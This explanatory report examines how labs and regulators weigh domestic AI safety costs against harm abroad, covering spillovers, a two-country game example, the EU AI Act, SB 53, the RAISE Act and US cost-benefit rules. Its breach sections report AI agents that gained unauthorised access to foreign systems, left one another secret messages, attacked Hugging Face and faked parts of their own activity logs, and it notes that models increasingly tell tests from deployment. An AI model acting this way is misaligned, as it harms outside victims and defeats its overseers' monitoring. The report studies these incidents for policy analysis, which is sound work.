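# How AI labs and national regulators weigh domestic safety costs against international spillovers

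## What is a cross-border spillover of AI risk, and who pays to prevent it?

Artificial intelligence (AI) safety covers the measures that developers and governments take to keep AI systems from causing accidents, helping criminals or escaping human control. These measures include testing models before release and passing laws that require such tests. Most of the concern is about general-purpose AI models, which can write text and software, answer scientific questions and, increasingly, operate computers on their own. A few companies, mainly in the United States and China, build the most capable of these models, and people in nearly every country use them.

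Safety measures therefore often protect people who did not pay for them. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment with advisers from over 30 countries and international organisations, that companies frequently deploy a system outside the country that developed it, and that harm may occur in a country that had no part in building it. A government considering a safety rule must weigh costs that fall mostly on its own companies and taxpayers against benefits that are partly shared by foreigners.

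### The basic terms

A spillover is an effect of one country's or company's AI activity or rules on people in other countries. If a criminal in Manila uses a Californian model to defraud a pensioner in Madrid, the pensioner's loss is a spillover, though some spillovers are welcome. Rules can also have effects abroad. For example, the European Union's AI Act may change products sold in Brazil, because a company that wants access to the European market may find one worldwide version cheaper than two. CeSIA's *International Governance*, a textbook chapter from a French AI safety centre, treats this as one form of the "Brussels Effect"; the other occurs when foreign legislators copy the European rules.

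An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on someone other than the party whose decision causes it. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a system that makes non-consensual intimate images. The victim suffers psychological and social harm, which the developer's production costs don't include. If the victim lives in a different country from the developer, the externality is also a cross-border spillover.

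Free riding means benefiting from others' safety measures without paying for one's own. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel et al., 2025) connects it to the economics of public goods, which anyone can use without leaving less for others, such as a stable climate. Once a lab publishes a method for detecting deception in a model, a competitor can adopt it without having funded any of the research.

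Leakage is the part of a safety measure's effect that is lost because risky work moves to, or speeds up in, a place without the measure. A company causes leakage if it responds to a new testing rule in its home country by training its next model somewhere without such a rule. Blomquist and colleagues call this movement "regulatory flight."

In a weakest-link problem, everyone's safety depends on the least careful participant. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) includes an example among companies, where strong security at one lab gives limited protection when competitors deploy systems that attackers can exploit.

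Only some parts of AI safety depend on many countries acting. The economist Scott Barrett sorts global public goods by what their supply depends on, and AI Impacts (2016), a research group, applied his scheme to AI. Disease eradication is a weakest-link good, since one neglected country can restart an epidemic. Limiting climate change depends on the total effort of all countries. Deflecting an asteroid takes only one capable country, which gains enough from the result to act alone. AI Impacts likened the technical problem of controlling very advanced AI to asteroid deflection, provided countries are not racing each other. It likened the restraint needed to prevent a grab for the technology's benefits to nuclear non-proliferation, where each country must refrain from something that tempts it. AI Impacts assumed that governments would run AI projects, and companies lead the work today, but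 the distinction is still useful. One rich country could fund a discovery that makes everyone safer, but it would still depend on its rivals to restrain themselves.

### How AI risk crosses borders

Most of the evidence on the six channels below comes from Bengio and colleagues, who reviewed research that appeared before December 2025.

- Foreign users can misuse a model. Leading systems have at least 700 million weekly users. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help a novice make a biological weapon, and an epidemic does not stop at the border of the country where it starts.
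- Attackers can use AI against computers abroad. In one competition an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software, and criminal and state-associated groups already use general-purpose AI in their operations. It remains unclear whether attackers or defenders will gain more.
- Models can spread as copies. Some developers publish a model's weights, the numerical parameters that make it work, so that anyone can download and modify it. Nobody can recall those copies, and users can strip out the safeguards. Theft would do the same to a model that its developer meant to keep private. There was no confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025, although AI data centres may be unable to withstand the best-resourced attackers.
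- AI agents, which carry out tasks with limited human oversight, can act on foreign systems directly. Developers can confine an agent to a "sandbox" that restricts what it can reach. That works badly for an agent whose job involves the open internet, and a harmful action then lands wherever the other machine happens to be.
- Humans could lose control of a system and have no clear path to regaining it. Bengio and colleagues judged that the systems they reviewed lacked the capabilities for this but were improving in relevant areas, such as autonomous operation. The country that built such a system would have no more control over it than any other.
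- Haste in one country can cause haste in another. A lab that delays a release for more testing risks losing customers to a less cautious competitor, and governments face a similar choice if they believe that other countries have no comparable safety measures. An accident in the second country is then partly the first country's doing, even though none of the first country's systems failed.

A home government has the most leverage over misuse of AI models that run on a company's servers, since the company can watch for abuse and close accounts. The government has almost no leverage over model weights that are already public, and little over how hastily a rival develops AI.

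### What safety costs at home

The domestic cost of safety is what a measure costs the country that adopts it: compliance, delay, lost business and lost lead over rivals.

California's SB 53 sets compliance requirements for frontier developers, the companies (or "labs") that train the most capable general-purpose models. They must maintain a safety framework, a published policy on which dangerous capabilities call for which safeguards. According to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?*, they must review the framework every year and publish a transparency report before releasing or modifying a frontier model. They must disclose critical safety incidents within fifteen days, or within 24 hours if the public faces an imminent threat. Penalties run up to $1 million per violation.

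Estimates of compliance costs are rough. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) put them at between 0.07% and 1.34% of the investment in a model, under a strict draft of the EU law that legislators were then negotiating. The smallest model required an investment of about €61 million, and compliance added about €0.8 million. This covered five extra staff for three months of internal tests, an outside evaluation, documentation and quality management. The share fell to 0.07% for a model that cost nearly €2 billion, because compliance costs grew far more slowly than the investment. The Future Society was campaigning for stricter rules, and its method makes the share look smaller by counting the full purchase price of chips that a company can reuse for its next model. Its use of San Francisco salaries throughout has the opposite effect.

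A US estimate is smaller still, though it covers reporting only. *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart, 2025) reports that the Commerce Department expected a proposed reporting rule to take 5,000 hours a year across at most 15 companies. If the rule reaches all 15, that is 333 hours each, or about two months of one person's time. Three industry groups objected that the true burden was significantly higher. They may well be right, but even at ten times the estimate, each of the 15 companies would need fewer than two full-time staff.

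The serious disagreement is about the other costs. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), which criticizes the case against AI rules, lists the claims it disputes. One is that money for assessments comes out of model development, which may put a venture-funded startup out of business. Another is that researchers and investors leave for jurisdictions with lighter rules. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, has warned that "regulatory arbitrage" will push AI development towards places with minimal oversight, and that even modest requirements could harm US national security by slowing progress. The compliance estimates above don't test these claims because none of them includes the cost of lost time.

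The lost business may be smaller than it sounds. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI regulation, argues that most of the economic gain from AI will probably come from applying it, and a rule that binds only frontier developers need not stop a hospital or a bank from doing so. But the study also concedes that, because Britain's market is limited, companies may leave to avoid regulation.

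Sharing safety work can also put a country at a disadvantage. Blomquist and colleagues point out that research into how a model reaches its outputs may improve oversight but also enable more powerful applications, so a country that publishes it may strengthen a competitor. This does not hold for all safety work. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), written by scientists from several countries, compares certain safety advances to the aviation safety information that Boeing and Airbus share, which gives neither company much of an advantage over the other. Both companies want to prevent crashes.

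### A two-country example

Suppose countries A and B can each adopt a safety rule that costs the adopter $10 billion and prevents $6 billion worth of harm at home and another $6 billion worth in the other country. These figures are invented. The table shows each country's gain or loss compared with neither adopting the rule.

| Situation | A | B | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither adopts | 0 | 0 | 0 |
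| Only A adopts | −4 | +6 | +2 |
| Both adopt | +2 | +2 | +4 |
| Only A adopts, and a third of the benefit leaks away | −6 | +4 | −2 |
| Both adopt, and a third leaks to countries outside | −2 | −2 | −4 |

The first case has no leakage. If A adopts the rule alone, it pays 10 for a benefit of 6, a net loss of 4, while B gains 6 at no cost. If both adopt, each pays 10 and avoids harm worth 12, a net gain of 2. But A does better by not adopting, whatever B does. If B adopts, A gains 6 by not adopting and only 2 by adopting. If B doesn't adopt, A gets 0 by not adopting and loses 4 by adopting. The same is true for B, so neither adopts and each forgoes the gain of 2.

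Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) applies the label to states' choices about AI and adds that the dilemma blocks cooperation where no third party can enforce a bargain. The label fits only if the rule costs between 6 and 12. Below 6, each country would adopt the rule for its own sake, and above 12, it would not be worth having even if the countries adopted it together. The disputes about compliance and delay matter so much because the size of those costs determines which case applies.

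When A acts alone, some of the risky work may move to B. If this leakage cancels a third of the rule's benefit, the rule avoids harm worth only 4 in each country. A loses 6, B gains 4, and together they end up 2 worse off than if A had done nothing. This is the sound part of the argument against going first. If B also adopts the rule, the work has nowhere to go in a two-country world, and each country gains 2 as before. Leakage therefore increases the loss from acting alone, but it also makes free riding less attractive, because a country that abandons a joint rule gets 4 instead of the 6 it would get without leakage.

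The result changes again if a third country stays outside the arrangement. If a third of the benefit leaks there even when A and B both adopt the rule, each pays 10 to avoid harm worth 8. With these numbers, the joint rule is worth its cost to A and B only if less than one sixth of the benefit leaks.

CeSIA says countries can't effectively regulate AI within their own borders. Its reasons include that developers in laxer countries could still deploy dangerous systems, and that there is a race to the bottom, in which governments that fear losing ground to less strict rivals loosen their rules one after another. CeSIA's answer is too strong for the example. Without leakage, A's rule avoids harm worth 12 at a cost of 10 even if A acts alone, so the rule works, but A has no selfish reason to adopt it.

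In a pure weakest-link problem, by contrast, a rule adopted by only one country would avoid no harm, so A would lose the full 10 by acting alone. But once both countries had adopted the rule, neither would want to abandon it, because its gain would fall from 2 to 0. The main difficulty would be getting each country to trust that the other would adopt the rule in the first place.

Joint action also has drawbacks that the table omits. Bengio and colleagues list limits on national sovereignty, long negotiations between countries with different values, and less room for regulatory experiments. If A counts these drawbacks as a loss of more than 2, it should reject the bargain.

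### Company, country and future

Arguments about AI rules often mix up three comparisons: company against society, country against world, and present against future. To separate them in the example, suppose the developer itself would lose only 1 from the accident that A's rule prevents. The developer would then weigh a loss of 1 against the cost of 10, while A's government would weigh a loss of 6 and a body that cared equally about both countries would weigh a loss of 12.

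Bengio and colleagues observe that firms have less incentive to prevent harms that are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. Domestic regulation or liability can supply the missing incentive for harm at home, but this does nothing about harm abroad. To address that, the company's government has to give some weight to foreigners' interests or reach an agreement with their governments.

Even a world government would face a separate problem, which is that the benefits of prevention may come much later than the costs. Suppose the harm is twenty years away and governments discount the future at 3% a year. A benefit of 12 is then worth about 6.6 today, less than the joint rule's cost of 10. Politics can shorten the horizon further. *The AI Risk Spectrum* contrasts the years or decades that safety cooperation requires with much shorter political timescales. It gives the example of a 2023 US executive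 order that required developers of powerful models to share safety details with the government. That requirement ended when the administration changed.

When a lab cuts a test short or a government declines an agreement, that is not good evidence of indifference to people abroad. The lab may be neglecting people in its own country, and the government may be thinking about the next election.

### The main actors

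The two countries in the example are identical, which real ones are not.

- The United States produced 64.5% of the "notable" AI models of 2024, in figures that Bengio and colleagues reproduce. Its states have passed modest laws that mirror industry practice, and CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes a federal aim to override that patchwork and reduce the compliance burden.
- China came second, with 24.2%. Its companies DeepSeek and Alibaba are important suppliers of open-weight models, which other countries can download and run.
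- The European Union builds far fewer leading models but controls access to a large market, and its AI Act sets transparency, copyright and safety requirements for general-purpose models.
- The United Kingdom is a mid-sized case. *From Turing to Tomorrow* warns that overly strict British rules may deny citizens the technology's benefits without much reducing global risk, while inaction would leave them with few tools to defend themselves.
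- Smaller and developing states mostly use AI from elsewhere. They share in the consequences, have little say over the source, and may fear, as Blomquist and colleagues report, that safety requirements will slow their own development.
- The leading labs include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI on the American side. They decide how much testing a model gets before release, and most of their risk management remains voluntary.

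## How is the cross-border reach of AI risk assessed?

AI developers do most of the assessment, by testing models before release. The EU AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act (signed in December 2025) set rules for how the largest labs make these assessments and what they must report to officials.

How well these laws protect people in other countries depends on whose injuries they count as harm, which models they cover, and who hears about an accident. A definition of harm that includes foreign victims does little for them if nobody has to tell their government about the accident.

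### Whose harm the legal definitions cover

The EU AI Act reserves its strictest duties for general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk". The European Commission's *Article 3* limits the term to risks that are specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models and have "a significant impact on the Union market", either from the models' reach or from negative effects on areas such as public health, fundamental rights or "the society as a whole". The Future of Life Institute's *Recital 110* reproduces examples from the Act's preamble, including major accidents, disruptions of critical sectors and damage to democratic processes.

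The definition doesn't specify whose health or which society it means. It could include everyone, but since the impact has to be on the Union market, the more natural reading is that harm abroad counts only if its effects reach Europe. An AI-assisted epidemic that began in Brazil would easily qualify, while a hack of an Australian government website probably would not. Article 3's term "widespread infringement" covers unlawful acts that harm people in several member states, but the article has no equivalent term for harm outside the Union.

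Labs can meet their duties on systemic risk by following a voluntary Code of Practice, whose text appears in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. Signatories commit to identify the systemic risks from a model, analyse each one, and decide whether it is acceptable. If it isn't, they add safeguards and repeat the process. If they are unsure which risks to include, they must refer to the Act's definition, so the Union market condition carries over into the Code. One recital mentions stakeholders likely to be affected by a model, who could include foreigners, but gives them no particular role.

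The Act's wording also creates a gap in timing. Article 3 excludes models that a developer uses for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the Union market. A research model that never goes on sale in Europe therefore seems to fall outside the definition, even if it damages other people's computers. The Code handles this better because its signatories also assess risk during development, with quick tests at set points and a full assessment before release.

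SB 53 makes no reference to a market. The statute, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) archives, uses the term "catastrophic risk". This is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will help cause "the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people" or over $1 billion of property damage in a single incident. The model must have done one of the following:

- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
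- carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime, such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight;
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

This definition doesn't limit where the people or property must be, so read literally, it counts 51 deaths in Jakarta the same as 51 deaths in Fresno. The law also isn't limited to developers based in California, as Gluck (2026) points out in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*. It does exclude risks from the federal government's lawful activity, which would seem to leave out foreigners harmed by a lawful American military operation.

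New York's definition is the same as California's. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which brought the RAISE Act into line with California's law, repeats California's thresholds and exclusions. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* also treats the two definitions as identical. The RAISE Act does have a geographic limit, but it depends on the model's location, not the victims'. According to Gluck, the act covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York. This probably excludes few popular chatbots, since New Yorkers use them, but it could exclude a model that a Californian lab keeps for internal use. Internal models caused some of the worst trouble of 2026.

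The laws also differ in who receives reports of serious accidents. In Europe, the developer reports to the Commission's AI Office and, "as appropriate", to national authorities, under a provision quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The Code adds deadlines of two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, according to BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

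| | EU AI Act | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the harm must fall | It must affect the Union market | Anywhere | Anywhere |
| Models covered | The most capable general-purpose models on the Union market | Models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations | The same, if someone develops, deploys or operates them partly in New York |
| Who receives incident reports | AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities | California's Office of Emergency Services | An office in New York's Department of Financial Services |
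| Usual deadline | "Without undue delay"; two or five days for some incidents under the Code | 15 days | 72 hours |

In the two-country example above, an assessor using the European definition would count the $6 billion of harm at home and only the part of the foreign $6 billion that affected the Union market. Under the American definitions, the assessor would count all $12 billion.

In practice, the American laws protect foreigners less than they appear to. SB 53 lists ten topics that a large developer's framework must address, and the location of the harm isn't one of them. Gluck adds that neither state explicitly requires any specific test. Because the damage must come from a single incident, widely scattered harm may never qualify. Suppose one model's agents caused $20 million of damage in each of 60 countries through separate break-ins. The total would be $1.2 billion, but no single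 incident would come close to the threshold.

### What the scientific evidence supports

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is the closest thing to an assessment that many governments share. Its conclusion about cross-border harm, that a system can hurt people in a country that had no part in building it, is a statement about how companies deploy AI and not an estimate of damage. Bengio and colleagues organise their evidence by type of risk. They do caution that risks may look different from one region to another, because adoption rates, infrastructure and institutions differ. (They also use "systemic risks" for something else: the effects of widespread AI use on society, such as job losses.)

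Bengio and colleagues describe the evidence as uneven. It is robust for harms from AI-generated media and for AI's ability to find software vulnerabilities. For risks that depend on future capabilities, it consists of modelling, laboratory studies and theoretical analysis. Even for well-documented harms, such as criminals' use of AI for scams and blackmail, systematic data on frequency and severity remain limited. For biological weapons, Bengio and colleagues find it difficult to assess how much the need for materials still holds attackers back.

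The evidence is best for harms that are mostly small and local, such as a scam with one victim, and worst for those that could reach every country, such as an epidemic or a loss of control over AI. Most of the cross-border risk may come from the events with the least data, so a regulator who counted only well-measured harms could miss most of it.

The tests have also become less reliable. Bengio and colleagues report that pre-release test results don't reliably predict a model's risk in use, and that models can increasingly distinguish tests from real deployment. A developer can therefore miss a dangerous capability even when it assesses a model in good faith.

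The *International AI Safety Report 2026* predates all of the breaches below. The breaches are real cases of a risk it described in more general terms, that agents act on their own and leave humans less time to intervene. They don't refute its judgement on loss of control, because its definition of that term is too narrow to cover them.

### The Medicare breach

In the clearest cross-border case, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicine gained unauthorised access in June 2026 to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's universal health insurance programme. On 23 November the Australian government released almost 100 pages of official emails and text messages, which Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses to reconstruct what followed. The dates are in Australian time, so some accounts put the breach a day earlier.

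- 19 June: The agent tries and fails to get non-public data from another Australian agency. It then turns to the Medicare portal and retrieves both public and non-public files.
- 12 August: By this date, OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach internally, after a review covering billions of agent runs.
- 10 September: OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs Medicare, at an address meant for security tips from the public.
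- 11 September: Staff find the email in a daily check of the inbox, almost 36 hours after it arrived.
- 15 September: The agency confirms the weakness and takes the portal offline.
- 19 September: The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of the breach.
- 24 September: The public learns of it from Prime Minister Anthony Albanese.
- 6 October: OpenAI apologises at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney.

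The direct harm was small. OpenAI said the agent had accessed aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and there was no evidence of access to patient records. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. Albanese was more critical of the delay. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Australia expressed "extreme concern" to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman.

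OpenAI took 83 days to tell anyone in Australia about the breach. Up to 54 of those days passed before the company recorded it, which was a failure of monitoring, and OpenAI then chose to wait at least another 29. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told the hearing the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first. He also said that staff had treated the breach as a technical matter and looked for technical counterparts, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks 'not good enough'*.

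Other attackers could presumably have exploited the weakness in the portal throughout the delay, which is a good reason to warn the victim before a complete account is available.

Australia also lost time, as the warning took nine days to get from a public inbox to the prime minister's office. The AI Safety Institute heard on the ninth day, after a ministerial adviser suggested contacting it because "we will get asked when they were advised". But Kwon agreed that the breach might never have come to light without OpenAI's email. Australia depended on a foreign company to discover and admit to an intrusion into its own system.

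### The other breaches of 2026

The most publicized case had an American victim, Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI tools. OpenAI agents attacked it in July. Mission Local (2026), a San Francisco news site, reports that the agents were taking an internal cybersecurity test, obtained internet access they were not supposed to have, and left one another secret messages on a message board. Around 1,200 agents found the board, and about 700 joined the attack. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without naming a culprit. Days later, KQED reported that OpenAI had admitted its models were responsible. They included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model that OpenAI had not yet released.

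The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) describes Hugging Face as a US technology firm, so the developer, OpenAI, and the direct victim of the attack were in the same country. The attack still mattered abroad because OpenAI found the Australian breaches while reviewing its records afterwards. Without the attack, Australia might have waited much longer to learn of them.

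A German website was another foreign target. Autonomous agents hijacked it in May, according to Reuters reporting from early September cited by Mission Local. The reporting linked the incident to OpenAI, which had not previously disclosed it.

Other labs had breaches as well. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports Anthropic's disclosure on 30 July that misconfigured tests going back to April had let models into the systems of three real organisations. Mission Local reports that Meta also disclosed unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems, but doesn't say in which countries. The evidence about Google is thin and needs confirmation from a better source. The Ukrainian news site bzh.life mentions in *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії* (2026) that Google's Gemini entered three companies' systems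 during a test in May. It calls this the first known case of its kind, which is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's breaches in April.

| Breach | Who ran the system | Victim | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Website hijacking, May | OpenAI | A German website | Press report in September |
| Medicare portal, June | OpenAI | Australian government | OpenAI's email of 10 September; public on 24 September |
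| Hugging Face, July | OpenAI | US company | Victim's disclosure on 16 July; OpenAI's admission days later |
| Tests from April | Anthropic | Three outside organisations | Anthropic's disclosure on 30 July |
| Tests in 2026 | Meta | Outside organisations | Meta's disclosure, by September |
| Test in May (unconfirmed) | Google | Three companies | Mention in a news report |

It is much harder to find out what the labs had assessed beforehand. SB 53 requires large developers to send California a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, normally every three months. Cal OES's California Cybersecurity Integration Center provides a confidential channel for these summaries, and the law exempts them from public records requests, so outsiders can't use them to check whether OpenAI had considered that a research agent might break into a government website. According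 to Information Age, the Medicare agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. This suggests that the company had aimed its precautions mainly at customers' use of its products rather than at its own experiments.

The outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack didn't settle the matter either. OpenAI gave two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, access to 18 days of activity, although the company had detected irregular behaviour as early as May. The researchers agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked. Mission Local quotes Nathan Calvin of the policy group Encode AI, who thought the report was good but said it barely addressed OpenAI's organisational failures.

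### Why California's law did not apply

At a state hearing on 10 August, an official from the Office of Emergency Services said that the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. On damage alone, this is clearly right, because nobody died and there was no sign of losses near $1 billion.

But SB 53 also requires a report when a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. In late August, after the official had given his view, METR reported that the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, which at least resembles such deception. The law exempts tests designed to provoke deceptive behaviour, but this was a test of hacking skill. There is a reasonable case that the attack was reportable after all, though it depends on how much the deception added to the risk of catastrophe.

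The Medicare breach is easier to classify. The agent got around a foreign agency's controls, not OpenAI's monitoring, and it hurt nobody, so SB 53 would not have required a report even if the agency had been in California.

A spokesperson for the emergency office told Mission Local that the law was never meant to require AI companies to report every cybersecurity incident. That is fair, because an office that received a report of every minor intrusion might miss the important ones. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes that SB 1047, his earlier and stricter bill that California's governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered the Hugging Face attack. Wiener has an interest in saying so, but OpenAI, which opposed SB 1047, now also wants SB 53 strengthened.

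The high damage threshold for reporting is a particular problem for other countries, because minor breaches are often the first evidence that a lab's controls don't work, and foreign governments can't inspect those controls themselves. A law could make unauthorised access to an outside system reportable whatever the damage, while excluding ordinary software faults.

### No duty to tell foreign governments

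Reports under SB 53 go to a state office. That office or the attorney general may pass them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies, but the law doesn't list foreign governments as recipients. The law also requires a warning to an appropriate authority within 24 hours, but only if people face an imminent risk of death or serious injury. That authority could conceivably be a foreign police force.

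New York gives its officials more discretion to share reports. They may, but don't have to, share them with "other governmental entities", a phrase not expressly limited to American ones. Under the European rules, reports go to the AI Office and to authorities within the Union. The experts who chaired the drafting of the Code's safety chapter noted that the AI Office would receive unique information about labs' risk management, and urged it to work much more closely with other jurisdictions. This was advice to the Commission, and the Code doesn't require it.

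Governments have reasons to be cautious about sharing reports. A report may reveal a weakness that the victim hasn't yet repaired, and the more governments receive it, the more likely it is to leak. California requires its officials to strongly consider trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security before they pass anything on. Governments that receive a warning may also want to keep it private for a while. A week after OpenAI's email, Australian officials were worried that the company would go public first, and the security chief at Services Australia planned to ask that neither side announce anything without the other's agreement.

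None of this is a strong reason not to tell the affected government privately. OpenAI has since shown it can do so quickly. Kwon said the company now notifies victims before it fully understands an incident, and that it had alerted the state of New South Wales to another breach within 48 hours. By the time of the hearing, it had told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents in which its agents acted in unintended ways.

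This practice is still voluntary, and OpenAI adopted it after a public scandal. Kwon said OpenAI would support mandatory disclosure, which the Australian government was considering in October for AI-related cybersecurity incidents. By late November, Information Age was reporting that dedicated AI safety legislation was planned for 2027. An Australian duty would protect Australians first. Other countries would benefit only if labs found it simpler to use one notification procedure everywhere, a kind of Brussels Effect.

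### No estimates of harm by country

Labs could already say more about where harm falls, because a developer can work out afterwards which countries its systems affected, at least for agents. OpenAI is searching about 50 petabytes of data for incidents, in a review that goes back to November 2025, and has identified individual Australian websites. Anthropic told the Sydney hearing that it had searched hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no similar breaches of Australian government sites.

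Australia got these answers at a hearing that the companies sent senior executives to. A small country with less commercial importance might not get the same response, but it wouldn't have to ask if labs published incident counts by country.

Estimating harm in advance is more difficult, and the number of users is a poor guide. Bengio and colleagues report that more than half the population uses AI in some countries, while the rate probably remains below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. Low use offers some protection from unreliable advice, but none from an epidemic or from an agent run in another country. An estimate for a country with few users would have to consider the strength of its hospitals and computer systems, which a developer in San Francisco may know little about.

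Even a rough estimate of cross-border reach would be useful. A lab could state which of its risk scenarios would mainly hurt its own users, which would hurt people elsewhere, and which it can't classify. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act requires this.

### Testing capacity and access

Governments could check the labs' assessments if they had enough skilled people and access to the models. The chairs of the EU Code's safety chapter doubted that the AI Office did. When the Commission published the Code, the chairs backed a proposal to expand the office's AI safety unit to 100 staff and the whole team implementing the Act to 200. They recommended following the example of the UK's AI Security Institute, because it approached leading researchers directly, hired quickly and paid far more than government usually does. They thought the Commission's own hiring rules would drive talent to Britain.

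However, the AI Office enforces a law, while the British institute has no regulation to enforce. Comparing their staff numbers would therefore be a poor way to judge which provides more protection, to its own citizens or to anyone else. Comparing the total budgets of the British institute and its American counterpart would have a similar flaw unless the figures separated salaries, computing and research grants.

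OpenAI says its review of past incidents costs more than $500,000 a day and occupies around 7,000 specialised chips. At that rate, reviewing one company's records for a year would cost over $180 million. Few governments could afford to repeat this for every lab whose agents might reach their websites, and it would be wasteful for each of them to try. They could instead share the results of one good investigation.

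A large testing budget would not be enough without access. In the Hugging Face case, the outside investigators had the expertise, but OpenAI decided which days they could examine and which subjects were off limits. A well-funded foreign government would face the same restrictions unless it could make access a condition of doing business in its market. The EU may be able to do that, but most countries cannot.

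## Do regulators count harm abroad when they judge a safety rule?

Regulators in the United States can count harm abroad, but they usually report it separately from domestic effects. Federal agencies must compare the costs and benefits of a major rule. Since February 2025 the White House has again told them to focus on people in the United States. The Biden administration had given them more room to include effects on people abroad.

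No government appears to have published a cost-benefit analysis of a frontier AI rule that puts a price on harm abroad. The best precedent is climate policy, where the US decision to count only domestic harm cut the official estimate of damage per tonne of carbon dioxide from about $50 to about $7.

### Standing

Cost-benefit analysis compares a proposed rule's expected costs and benefits, usually in money. People have standing if the analyst counts their gains and losses. If foreigners have no standing, the analyst counts their losses as zero, however large.

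In the two-country example above, an analyst who counts only A's residents finds that A's rule brings a net loss of $4 billion and advises against it. Another analyst, who agrees completely about the technology and the risk but also counts B's residents, finds a net gain of $2 billion.

Standing applies to costs too, so leaving foreigners out can make a rule look better as well as worse, which matters for labs that sell worldwide. Suppose foreign shareholders and customers of A's labs end up paying $5 billion of the rule's $10 billion cost. A strictly domestic analysis then counts only the other $5 billion, which is less than the $6 billion benefit at home, and the rule passes.

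The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sets the method federal agencies use to assess rules. Under OMB's *Circular No. A-4* (2023), an agency that counted benefits to foreigners generally had to count their compliance costs too, and vice versa. An agency that counted only domestic effects still had to estimate how much of a foreign producer's costs would be passed on to Americans, for example through higher prices.

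### The path of a US federal rule

An agency can issue a rule only if Congress has given it the authority. A major rule then goes through five stages.

1. **Agency analysis.** The agency identifies the problem, forecasts what would happen without the rule, and compares alternatives. It prices the effects where it can, and otherwise counts them in physical units or describes them in words.
2. **White House review.** The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), a unit of OMB, reviews the draft, gathers objections from other agencies and negotiates changes.
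3. **Public comment.** The agency publishes the proposal, usually for 60 days. When the Government Accountability Office looked at 51 rules in 2012, it found that agencies had changed 31 of them, most often in response to comments.
4. **Final rule.** The agency answers the comments, and OIRA reviews the final version before publication.
5. **Court challenge.** Companies, states or others whom the rule harms can sue. Among other things, judges ask whether the agency's choices were "arbitrary and capricious", which in practice means whether it gave adequate reasons for them.

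Until 2025, agencies with some independence from the president could skip the White House review. OMB's *Interim Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14215* (2025) requires them to submit their drafts too. The change could affect AI because it covers the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices.

Rules that are "economically significant" get the most demanding analysis. OIRA's *Executive Order Submissions Under Review* (2026) defines these as rules with an annual effect on the economy of at least $100 million, or with a material adverse effect on areas such as jobs, the environment or public health. The Biden administration had raised the monetary threshold to $200 million, so older descriptions often give that figure.

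### Circular A-4 in 2003 and 2023

Circular A-4 is OMB's handbook for analyzing the costs and benefits of regulations. It shapes the cost-benefit estimate that officials, journalists and judges see first, but it doesn't decide whether a rule goes ahead.

| | 2003 version | 2023 version |
|---|---|---|
| Main analysis | Effects on US citizens and residents | The same "in many circumstances" |
| Effects on foreigners abroad | Reported separately | In a supplementary analysis, or in the main one in certain cases |
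| Domestic figures | Always in the main analysis | Reported separately if the main analysis is global, unless the agency can't isolate them accurately |
| In force | 2003 to 2023, and again since February 2025 | November 2023 to February 2025 |

The 2023 version gave four examples of when foreigners might belong in the main analysis:

- the effects on them are a useful proxy for effects on Americans that are hard to estimate;
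- the effects on them are a proxy for national interests, such as security or diplomacy;
- counting them supports international cooperation, because other countries may then follow suit or keep up their own efforts;
- domestic or international law requires or supports a global calculation.

The first three depend on benefits to Americans. So even the Biden administration mostly treated harm to foreigners as evidence about American interests and gave it little weight of its own. *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* describes the 2023 version as recommending "a global point of view", which is stronger than the circular's own wording.

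That wording also let agencies count more effects as domestic. These included effects on US strategic interests, such as the chance that a rule would induce "strategic reciprocity" abroad. OMB thought such effects were especially likely for global public goods, and Blomquist and colleagues place parts of AI safety in that category.

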